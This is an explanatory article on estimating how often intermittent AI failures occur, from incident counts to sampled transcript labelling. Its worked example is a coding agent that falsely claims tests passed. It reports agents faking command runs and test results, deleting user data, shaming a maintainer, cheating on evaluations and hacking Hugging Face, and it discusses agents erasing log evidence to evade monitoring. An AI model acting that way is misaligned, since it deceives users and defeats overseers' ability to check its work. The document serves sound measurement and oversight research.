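# Measuring how often an intermittent AI failure happens: from incident reports to systematic evaluation

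## What an intermittent failure is and what its rate counts

An intermittent failure of an AI system is a fault that appears in some sessions but not in others that look similar. For example, a chatbot answers in English forty times, then switches to Korean mid-sentence on the forty-first. A coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands by itself) reports that all tests pass without having run them, but runs them the next day on a similar job. An engineer who tries the same prompt may see nothing wrong even when the user's report is correct. To judge how serious the fault is, they need to know its rate, which is the number of failures out of the number of chances to fail.

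False reports of finished work occur even in ordinary benchmark runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks and compared each agent's closing claim of success with a fresh run of the task's own grading program. They confirmed false claims in every model, though their check shows only that a claim was false, not whether the model suspected this. When they ran each task five times under identical settings, the grade (pass, partial or fail) varied between runs for 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the configuration.

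### Why the same request can succeed and then fail

A request is one message to the model together with the reply. The model writes the reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a program called the decoder picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a different draw can affect an agent. In an agent, a program around the model reads the model's text as an action, such as a command or a file edit, carries it out and feeds the result back as input for the next step. A different token may change only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can lead to a different command, whose result affects every later step. Suppose that after an edit the model gives a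 99% probability to starting a test command and 1% to starting its closing summary. About one run in a hundred then skips the tests and goes straight to the summary, where the model is still likely to write that the tests passed.

These draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the same model would write the same text again if it had the same input, generator state and numerical environment. A customer of a commercial service controls hardly any of this. The customer may be able to set the temperature, which governs how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Setting it to zero makes the decoder always take the most probable token, which should remove chance, but even this is not enough to make the output repeatable.

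*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why replies still differ. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. Other customers' requests therefore slightly change the token probabilities for a given prompt, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, the change can reverse their order. Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on an open model and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After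 the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Hardware can also make a model's output vary. In the experiments of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the variation in the top token's probability depended on the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size, and 32-bit arithmetic largely removed the problem. Such rounding differences are mostly harmless, but a bug can go unnoticed among them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routine for finding the most probable tokens that sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. Whether the bug appeared even depended on whether debugging tools were switched on.

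A model's output also depends on the earlier conversation, which the model receives along with the latest message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared models on six kinds of writing and coding task, giving the full specification either in one message or in pieces over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the specification came in pieces. The models' best-case results dropped somewhat, but the gap between their best and worst results grew much more, and users experience that gap as intermittency. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report from the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a further source of variation in long sessions, called "compaction". When a conversation nearly fills the model's input, the software has the model summarise it and start afresh from the summary. In tests, performance fell as the number of compactions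 in a session rose. The model may therefore receive very different inputs in two sessions that end in the same request.

The product can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three such changes in Anthropic's coding agent. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning and explained the change in an in-product dialog. On March 26, it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the software keep clearing it on every later turn, and no dialog warned users. The bug didn't affect customers who never left a session idle that long. On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt coding quality. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different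 schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

The causes matter for measurement because rerunning a request can reproduce only some of them. Each rerun gets a new random draw and may run under a different server load, but it does not recreate a four-hour conversation or restore last month's version of the product.

### Twelve complaints

A hypothetical company runs a coding agent that handles 40,000 sessions a month. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, with one or more requests. In one month, 12 sessions draw complaints that the agent claimed to have run tests it had not run.

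People at the company might conclude that the failure exists, that it is becoming more frequent, or that it has some particular rate. The first conclusion needs only one session whose log contains the false claim but no test run. The second needs the same measurement at two dates, and it can be true even if nobody knows the rate at either date. For example, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), about a verbal tic in OpenAI's models, reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. On its own, that percentage is consistent with a rise from 1% of replies to 2.75%, or from one reply in a million to 2.75 in a million.

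A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of requests, sessions or users in which the failure could have occurred. The Codex investigation shows how separate the three conclusions can be. Public complaints had been increasing, so the team looked for a large fault that would explain a steady decline, but found no conclusive one. It did find a bug that made replies switch language mid-sentence, and estimated that it affected under 0.25% of sessions. This gave a rough upper limit on the bug's rate, but the complaints still had no single explanation.

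For the invented agent, the obvious division is 12 by 40,000, which gives 0.03%. That is a reporting rate. It says how often a session led to a complaint, and it mixes together how often the agent failed and how often a user noticed and bothered to write in. If all 12 complaints are correct,

reporting rate = failure rate × share of failing sessions that draw a complaint.

The failure rate is 0.3% if one failing session in ten leads to a complaint, and 3% if one in a hundred does. The 12 complaints are compatible with either rate, because nobody has measured what fraction of failing sessions lead to a complaint. Users can easily miss a false claim about tests, since they have to check for a test run that is absent. A complaint may also be mistaken, if the user overlooked a test run that did take place.

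The denominator can also mislead. A session spent writing documentation may have no tests to run, in which case the failure can't occur. If only 15,000 of the 40,000 sessions gave the agent any tests to run, the same 12 complaints amount to 0.08% of the sessions where the failure was possible, compared with 0.03% of all sessions. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell which sessions were counted.

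### Requests, sessions and users

Suppose a careful audit finds the failure in 0.8% of all sessions, which is 320 sessions a month, or about 27 for every complaint. Suppose also that the company has 2,000 users with 20 sessions each, that each session contains 30 requests, and that a failing session contains one false claim. The same fault then has at least three rates.

| Unit | Exposure per month | Failures | Failure rate |
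|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,200,000 | 320 | 0.027% |
| Session | 40,000 | 320 | 0.8% |
| User | 2,000 | about 297 users with at least one | 14.8%, if sessions are independent |

The largest rate is more than 500 times the smallest. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault is a real example of how the rate depends on what is counted. It affected 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour and about 30% of Claude Code users over the period.

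The first two rows of the table come from counting alone, but the third depends on the sessions being independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. If a session fails with probability 0.008, it goes well with probability 0.992. All 20 sessions then go well with probability 0.992²⁰, or 0.852, so the chance of at least one failure is 14.8%. For a per-session rate *p* and *n* sessions, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

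Failures are often not independent across sessions, because most of the causes above depend on the user. One user always works in very long conversations, another leaves sessions idle over lunch, and a third has a project whose test command takes twenty minutes. At one extreme, all 320 failures fall on 16 users, who meet the fault in every one of their 20 sessions, while the other 1,984 never see it. The per-user rate is then 0.8%. At the other extreme, 320 different users meet it once each, and the per-user rate is 16%. The per-session rate is the same in all of these cases. With *n* sessions per user, a per-session rate of *p* therefore only places the per-user rate between *p* and *n* times *p* (or 100%, if that is smaller). A more precise figure requires counting affected users directly.

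How failures are spread across users also affects how soon the company hears about them. Sixteen people whose agent invents test results every working day will probably complain sooner than 300 people who each saw one false sentence in a month.

### The same average, spread thinly or concentrated

Failures can cluster on particular prompts as well as on particular people. For a single prompt, the useful quantity is the elicitation probability, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that a sampled reply to that prompt shows the behaviour in question. One run shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but the share of failures over many runs estimates the probability. If "New York City" had been a failure in the Feynman experiment, the elicitation probability for that prompt on that server would have been about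 0.8% (8 in 1,000).

The failure rate over a body of traffic is the average of the elicitation probabilities of the prompts in it, and very different collections can have the same average. Take two versions of the coding agent. In the thin version every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.8%. In the concentrated version 1% of the prompts (say, those from projects with a broken test set-up) fail 80% of the time, and the rest never fail. Both versions average 0.8%, and a simple random sample of sessions could not tell them apart. Here is the chance that each of three tests shows at least one failure:

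| Test | Thin | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random prompts, one run each | 55% | 55% |
| One random prompt, 100 runs | 55% | 1% |
| A prompt that has already failed once, 20 more runs | 15% | practically 100% |

A tester looking for a concentrated failure needs many different prompts, because repeating one harmless prompt reveals almost nothing. Once the tester finds a prompt that triggers the failure, a handful of runs will confirm it. Finding a thin failure takes many runs, but the choice of prompt doesn't matter. The last row also explains a common disagreement. An engineer takes the prompt from a complaint, runs it 20 times, sees no failure and closes the ticket. If the failure is concentrated and the rerun restores the original conditions, that result is strong evidence against the complaint. If the failure is thin, 20 clean runs had an 85% chance of happening anyway.

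Both patterns occur in practice. Mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of the word. The word was nearly 80 times as frequent per response under that setting as outside it, so a test that left the setting out would have missed most of the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found the thin pattern in requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Many prompts that the model nearly always refused still had a small chance of eliciting a harmful reply, and across enough prompts the chance of at least one such reply became high, even when no single prompt was likely to produce one. Similarly, if every session with the coding agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, 100 reruns of any prompt would have a 1% chance of showing the fault, while a month of 40,000 independent sessions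 would have a 98% chance of containing it.

Average scores hide this difference at high failure rates as well as low ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They propose running each task several times, computing its success rate *p̂*, and averaging (2*p̂* − 1)² over the tasks. On this measure of consistency, an agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the others scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. The measure is less useful for rare failures, because nearly every run succeeds in either case. The thin version of the coding agent would score about 0.97 and the concentrated one about 0.99. The repeated runs of Sediqin and colleagues have a similar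 limitation. More than half of their tasks kept the same grade all five times, which suggests that much of the instability comes from particular tasks, but a task with a 0.8% chance of failing would also pass all five runs 96% of the time.

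## What counts of public incident reports can and cannot show

Before a failure of the coding agent becomes a complaint, the user has to notice it and then take the trouble to write in. A public count of AI incidents adds a further step, because whoever keeps the count has to find what the user posted. The expected number of counted reports is therefore a product of five factors:

counted reports = exposure × failure rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being posted × chance of being found.

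Each chance applies only to failures that passed the previous step, so the chance of posting is the share of noticed failures that somebody posts about. For the invented agent, suppose users notice a quarter of the false claims about tests and complain about 15% of those, and the company records every complaint. At the failure rate of 0.8% assumed earlier, users notice 80 of the month's 320 failures and report 12.

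Publicly reported failures also differ systematically from unreported ones, a problem statisticians call selection bias. A deleted folder is hard to miss and makes a good story, while a false claim about tests looks like any other closing summary. This bias distorts the apparent mix of failures as well as their total.

A comparison of report counts from two dates depends only on how much each factor changed. Suppose reports rise 4.9-fold while usage doubles, users become 1.5 times as likely to post a failure they notice, and the person counting finds 1.2 times as large a share of the posts. If users notice failures as often as before, the failure rate rose by a factor of 4.9 / (2 × 1.5 × 1.2), or 1.36. But if usage, noticing, posting and finding each grow by 49%, reports rise about 4.9-fold with no change in the failure rate.

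### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The figure of 4.9 comes from a real count in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. They searched the social network X for posts in which users showed an AI system scheming. Scheming, as they define it, is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or users intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only covertness or only a misaligned goal, as when an agent openly ignores an instruction. Their examples of covertness include pretending to run commands, so the invented agent's false claims could qualify.

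The collection covers posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a term suggesting scheming ("deceive", "without permission") or alarm ("yikes"), and include either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap language model then screened the posts and was told to keep borderline ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts along with their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that makes a scheming-related explanation more plausible than a mundane one, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor.

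| Stage | Number remaining | How a real failure can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that match the search | 3,391,950 | The user posts on another site, or attaches no image or link |
| Posts that pass screening | 183,420 | The first model takes the post for a joke or hype |
| Posts that score 5 or more | 895 | The evidence is thin, or the failure looks like an ordinary mistake |
| Separate incidents | 698 | Software merges it with a similar incident |

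The last stage removed duplicates in three steps. Software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which turned 895 posts into 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action (say, "Claude" and "deleted data") if the posts fell within 60 days of each other and their wording overlapped at least slightly. That left 690 groups. A final review of every group with three or more posts joined two of them and split two others, leaving 698.

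Posts about the same event had to be merged, since one event, in which an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. But the final review introduced errors. It counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although two describe the deletion of the same database and another two describe the wiping of the same codebase. A few such errors make little difference to a total of 698 incidents. The paper calls this review manual, but its software list gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool.

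The choice of cut-off matters far more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a slightly more generous scorer would have given a 5 to some of the posts that got a 4. Differences of one point are ordinary on this scale. When two human experts scored 52 posts to test the method, they discussed a post only if their scores differed by more than two points, and otherwise took the average. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other. That is a good result for the scale as a whole, but it doesn't show how reliably the model separates a 4 from a 5. Because genuine incidents are scarce among the screened posts, many of the 895 could be false alarms even if the model wrongly flagged only a tiny share of the other posts.

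A uniformly stricter or looser scorer would change every month's count but might not change the trend. The trend is more likely to be distorted if the posts change over time in ways that affect their scores.

### The fivefold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the collection and 319 in the last 32 days, 4.9 times as many. According to their significance tests, random variation in the daily counts is very unlikely to have produced the difference. But the tests would have produced the same result if the failure rate had stayed constant and users had become about five times as likely to post about a failure.

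To check whether reported incidents rose simply because people were talking more about AI, the team compared them with two other series from X. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479. The team also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated that incidents grew by about 47% a month, or roughly 27% a month after allowing for both comparison series.

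These comparisons rule out the simplest explanations. If X had merely gained users, if alarm had led people to post more about AI in general, or if the search tool had begun returning more posts of every kind, all three series should have grown at similar rates. But the comparisons don't rule out a change specific to well-documented agent failures, which would raise the incident count and barely affect the other two series.

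Wider use of agents is one such change, and neither comparison series counts agent sessions. AI companies released several models built for agent work during those five months, and OpenClaw appeared in November. Someone who switches from asking a chatbot questions to letting an agent run commands may write about AI no more often than before, but the agent has many more chances to delete a file or skip a test than the chatbot did.

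Posting habits could also have changed. The scoring model was instructed to give zero to any post without a transcript. If users began attaching full terminal logs instead of cropped pictures, more posts would reach a score of 5 without any increase in failures or posts. Users may also have become more watchful. In February, after a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a blog post shaming him. This incident, the only one to score 8, gave people who read about it a reason to watch their own agents more closely.

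Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the increase in reported incidents could reflect a growing propensity to scheme, wider deployment of agents, heavier use or changes in reporting. They say that estimating the true propensity would require "denominator data", the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, and that their method cannot provide it. They consider the true rate almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because many users never post, developers often can't share transcripts from work, and the search covered only one platform. They say nobody can determine how much higher it is without the companies' internal monitoring data.

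Incident reports are much better evidence that a behaviour exists than of how often it happens, because showing that it exists needs no denominator. A single authentic transcript shows that the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. Two incidents in the collection closely resemble the invented example. In one, a coding agent claimed to have saved files to disk when it had not, and confirmed the claim when the user twice asked it to check. In the other, an AI system admitted making up the results of trading tests it had never run. The first case also shows how much noticing a failure depends on luck. The user lost the data only when the session was compacted, because until then they were still in the model's input. If the session had ended earlier, the false claim might have done no visible harm.

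Individual reports may be fake, since anyone can doctor a screenshot. The team instructed the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### The count since March

CLTR continues the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory told the Guardian that there were more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports a total of more than 1,600 for the year, most of them posted by software developers.

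Whether July was a record depends on where the months begin, because the study had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which discusses the Guardian's chart, describes a peak in March, a decline over the next few months and a surge in July. On these figures, the number of incidents in July was about the same as at the end of the study. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month, there would have been about 2,000 in July.

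The slower growth in reports since March is no better evidence about the models than the fast growth before it. Fewer people may have been using agents in the spring, or users may have grown tired of posting about failures that no longer surprised anyone. The surge in July could also have come from a change in users' behavior. That month, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Common Dreams, *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*). The news could have led users to inspect their agents' work more carefully and post what they found more readily.

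### Lists with other filters

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies heavily on news reports, had reached incident number 1,697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a police officer who used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. The harm came from a person misusing a system that apparently worked. A false claim about tests is instead a fault in the system itself, and it would hardly ever make the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected in the database.

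The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that classifies news articles largely by machine. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, it was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025. CLTR's figure for July 2026 is similar, but this is a coincidence because the two projects count different things. The OECD monitor recorded the news of CLTR's July figures as one incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, although CLTR had counted more than 300 events.

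METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a much shorter list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where METR had identified more than 100 solutions that cheated and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies supplied the remaining two anonymously.

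Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have described more of its incidents in detail, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. A developer that published nothing would have no cases in the count, however often its models misbehaved.

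METR also reports that none of the 44 cases involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges this and says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

The companies' own files may contain far more incidents than any public list. Citing Axios, Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents", many of them not yet public. These include events from internal testing, so comparing them with the observatory's 1,600 would not give a reporting rate. Companies also disclose incidents late. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) has an October 9 entry about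 a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. A count by month of occurrence therefore has to be revised as late disclosures arrive, while a count by month of disclosure shows when companies made their announcements.

### Comparing the mix of reports

Medicines regulators also lack a denominator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues liken their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected reactions to a medicine. Nobody knows how many patients had the same reaction but did not report it. An analyst can still compare the mix of reports across drugs, a technique known as disproportionality analysis. If rashes make up 20% of the reports for one drug and 5% of those for other drugs, the first drug deserves a closer look.

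The company with the coding agent could apply it to complaints. Suppose a forum where users discuss coding agents has the following posts in one month:

| Product | False claims about tests | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The company's agent | 12 | 48 |
| All other coding agents | 30 | 570 |

False claims about tests make up 20% of complaints about the company's agent and 5% of complaints about the others. Analysts often compare odds instead of percentages. The odds are 12/48, or 0.25, for the company's agent and 30/570, or 0.053, for the others. Their ratio, called the reporting odds ratio, is 4.75. Because there are so few complaints, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples) is wide, running from about 2.3 to 9.9.

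The odds ratio is useful because much of the reporting chain cancels out of it. Exposure multiplies both numbers in a product's row, so it disappears when one is divided by the other. If one product's users are more talkative about every kind of failure, that factor disappears too. Some failures are easier to notice than others, but if this is equally true for all products, it cancels when the analyst compares the two rows. What remains is

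reporting odds ratio = (*r*₁ / *s*₁) ÷ (*r*₂ / *s*₂),

where *r* is the rate of false claims about tests, *s* is the rate of all other failures, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the company's agent and the other agents.

This cancellation fails if users of one product pay special attention to one kind of failure. For instance, a widely read post might warn customers of the company's agent about invented test results, so that only they start checking for them. The other complaints must also be a suitable baseline. Suppose the company fixes half of the faults behind its 48 other complaints. Its row then has 12 complaints about false claims and 24 others, and the odds ratio doubles to 9.5, although the agent makes false claims as often as before. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can't be converted into a failure rate.

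Proportions can mislead in the same way when they change over time. MIT's *incident timeline* shows how a language model classified every entry in the AI Incident Database. The share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose year after year. Capability failures could still have increased in number. If they make up 40 of 100 entries in one year and 60 of 300 in a later one, their share falls from 40% to 20% while their number rises by half.

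CLTR's comparison of incidents with screened posts is also a disproportionality analysis, but it compares two periods instead of two products. Incidents rose from about 0.2% of screened posts to 0.6%. Dividing by the number of screened posts removes any influence that affects both counts equally, such as growth in the number of people on X, but it does not remove the effect of a shift from chatbots to agents.

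### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals they can't see. A biologist nets 50 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she nets 40 fish and finds marks on 10 of them. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the lake holds about 200. In general, if the two catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ animals and *m* of them appear in both, the estimated population is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

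Two lists of failing sessions can take the place of the two catches. Suppose the coding agent has a thumbs-down button, and in the same month users press it and mention a false claim about tests in 20 sessions. Three of those sessions also appear in the 12 complaints. The estimate is 12 × 20 / 3, or 80 failing sessions. The two lists together contain 29 different sessions, so an estimated 51 are on neither list.

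This estimate is fragile because the overlap is only three sessions. One more shared session would lower it to 60, and one fewer would raise it to 120. A common correction for small samples adds one to each of the three numbers before the calculation and subtracts one from the result, which gives 67.

Even a precise estimate would miss most of the failures. The invented month had 320 failing sessions, and users noticed the false claim in 80 of them. They complained about 12 of those 80 (15%) and pressed the button in 20 (25%). If the two decisions are independent, about three sessions end up on both lists, and the calculation gives 80, the correct number of noticed failures. The other 240 could not enter either list, so the overlap contains no information about them. A third list that also relied on users would have the same gap.

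Several other assumptions have to hold. Both lists must cover the same period and the same kind of failure, and every entry must be genuine. Whoever compares them must recognise when two entries refer to the same session, because each missed match shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate. A session's presence on one list must also not affect its chance of appearing on the other. If the angriest users both press the button and write in, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If users who have pressed the button feel they have done enough and don't write in, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

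Public incident lists violate these assumptions badly, so the overlap between CLTR's 698 incidents and the AI Incident Database would not give a reliable estimate of the total number of scheming incidents. The database includes human misuse that CLTR would exclude, and a post that spreads widely on X can become the news story that puts the same event into the database. Matching reports of the same event would also be difficult, as it was for the Replit posts within a single list.

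The company can account for failures that users don't notice by compiling a list independently of users, for example by checking a random sample of session logs. In a sample of 1,000 sessions, about eight would contain a false claim about tests, and most likely none of the eight would have led to a complaint. With no overlap between the sampled failures and the complaints, capture-recapture would not give a usable estimate. It would also be unnecessary, because the sample already gives an estimated failure rate of about 0.8%.

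## Defining the failure and labelling transcripts

To estimate a failure rate from a random sample of session logs, someone must be able to decide whether each session failed. This can be difficult when the failure is a false claim about tests. An agent may run three tests out of forty and write that all tests pass, or run all forty, change one more line of code and repeat the earlier result without rerunning the tests. Two people who label such sessions differently will get different rates from the same logs. The usual remedy is to read transcripts before writing the definition, then check that two people apply it the same way before counting failures.

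### Reading without fixed categories

The first readers should describe what goes wrong in their own words instead of choosing from a list, a method social scientists call open coding. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators applied it to agent logs in two passes. They first marked every point at which an agent failed to make progress towards a correct outcome, including failures from which it later recovered, and noted the step number, a short description and a reason. They then picked out the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators worked backwards from the failing test output. They found the step that had produced the error, then kept asking which earlier decision had led to it.

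For the invented agent, a reader might note "reports 40 passing tests, but the only test command timed out". This is more useful than "hallucination" because another reader can check it against the log. The readers then group similar notes. One group might be sessions with no test command, another sessions where the command crashed, and a third sessions where a later edit made a real result out of date.

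A ready-made list of categories can miss a project's most important failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project whose early list left out the failures that dominated its logs, although published lists covered related ones. Some failures also fit no single category. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a system that automates open coding, and compares its results with a list that experts built from about 500 logs per benchmark. AutoTraceGT found agents that announced a change of plan and never carried it out. The experts' list assigned each failure to a single module, such as planning, so none of its labels fitted this one.

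*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats a recommendation to start with at least 100 logs, but notes that this number was chosen without measurement. For a rare failure, 100 random sessions are too few. At a failure rate of 0.8%, there is a 45% chance that none of them contains a false claim about tests. The people reading the transcripts should therefore add sessions that drew complaints or that turn up in a search for phrases like "tests pass". These extra sessions help define the failure, but they cannot count towards the rate.

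### Writing the definition

The company might define a failed session as one in which the agent tells the user that it ran a test, or that a test passed, but the log shows no completed run of that test before the claim. The company would still have to decide how to label borderline cases.

| What the log shows | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No run; the agent writes "the tests should pass now" | Sound | This is a prediction |
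| The test command crashed before any test started; the agent reports a pass | Failure | No test completed |
| Three of 40 tests ran; the agent writes "all tests pass" | Failure | The claim covers 37 tests that did not run |
| All tests ran, then the agent edited the code and repeated the result | Sound, with a note | The run took place, but the result is out of date |
| The user ran the tests and pasted the output | Sound | The pasted output shows a completed run |
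| The agent made a false claim and corrected it two messages later | Failure | The rate counts every session with a false claim |
| Part of the log is missing | Cannot tell | A run may have taken place in the missing part |

Reasonable people could make some of these decisions differently. If 280 sessions a month contain an outdated result and no other false claim, counting them would raise the failure rate from 0.8% to 1.5%. Anyone who quotes the rate should therefore quote the definition with it. The readers should also record whether each session gave the agent any tests to run, so the company can choose its denominator later.

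The definition leaves out whether the agent meant to deceive, because this can rarely be determined from a log. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examined agents on research tasks, experts agreed more easily on contradictions between files, such as code that did not match the report, than on failures that required judging the agent's thinking. A claim without a matching test run is the first kind of failure.

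### Measuring agreement between two readers

Next, two people label the same sessions without seeing each other's labels. Suppose they label 1,000 random sessions, then a second set of 100 that includes many suspected failures added by the company. They disagree about 12 sessions in each set.

| | 1,000 random sessions | 100 sessions with many suspected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers mark a failure | 4 | 40 |
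| Only the first reader does | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second reader does | 6 | 6 |
| Neither does | 984 | 48 |
| Agreement | 98.8% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 98.0% | 50.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.76 |

In the random sample, each reader marks 10 sessions, or 1%. If both handed out their labels at random, they would both mark a given session with probability 0.01 × 0.01 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.99 × 0.99. They would therefore agree on 98.02% of the sessions by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses how far two people exceed chance, as a share of the most they could exceed it by:

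kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.988 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or 0.39, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Someone who marked every session as sound without opening a log would agree with the first reader on 99% of the random sample, more than the second reader did, but would get a kappa of 0.

The two readers would also report the same failure rate of 1%, although they agree on only four of the 16 sessions that either of them marked. Two readers can therefore report the same rate without having marked the same sessions.

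In the second set, the readers agree less often but have a much higher kappa, because chance would produce far less agreement when nearly half the sessions are failures. Kappa depends on the mix of sessions as well as on the readers, so the 0.76 does not apply to ordinary traffic. It helps to report the four counts along with kappa.

Published agreement rates can also overstate how well a model labels transcripts. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites an earlier check that compared a language model's labels with experts' labels on MAST, a list of 14 failure modes, and found 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. If accuracy there means the share of matching labels, about 74% would have matched by chance. For *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents working together, experts checked a model's labels on 50 logs and agreed with 48, or 96%, with a confidence interval from 86% to 99%. That may be good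 evidence that the model can label the study's categories, but the same result would be poor evidence that a model can detect a rare failure. If the failure had occurred in only two of 50 sessions, a model that never flagged it would also have agreed with the experts on 48.

### Revising and freezing the definition

Disagreements between labellers show where the definition needs another rule. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled all 536 failures of multi-agent systems. They agreed least on whether an agent was repeating itself or had stalled, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.374. That category also accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels added in the final annotation, so the team wrote an explicit decision rule for it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports initial kappas of about 0.3 to 0.4 and attributes them largely to ambiguous boundary cases and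 inconsistent readings of fine-grained categories. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, three experts needed five rounds to reach a kappa of 0.85 on a sample of 50 logs.

Agreement should be calculated from the labels readers gave before discussing them, as in *Repair or Resample?*, because labels always match after readers have settled their differences. The last round should also use new sessions, because readers may remember what they decided about the old ones.

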